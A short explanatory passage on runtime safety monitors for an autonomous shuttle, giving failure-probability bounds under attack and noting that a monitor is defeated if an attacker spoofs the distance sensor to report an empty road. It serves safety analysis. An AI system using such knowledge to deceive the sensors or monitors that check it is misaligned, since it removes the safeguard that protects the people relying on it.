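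A monitor keeps more of its value under attack. If an attacker can make the shuttle's network fail every time, the bound rises from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, the chance that the monitor is flawed. This holds only while the attacker can't change the monitor or deceive the sensor that measures distance. If the attacker can make that sensor report an empty road, even a monitor with a perfect proof will let the shuttle keep driving.
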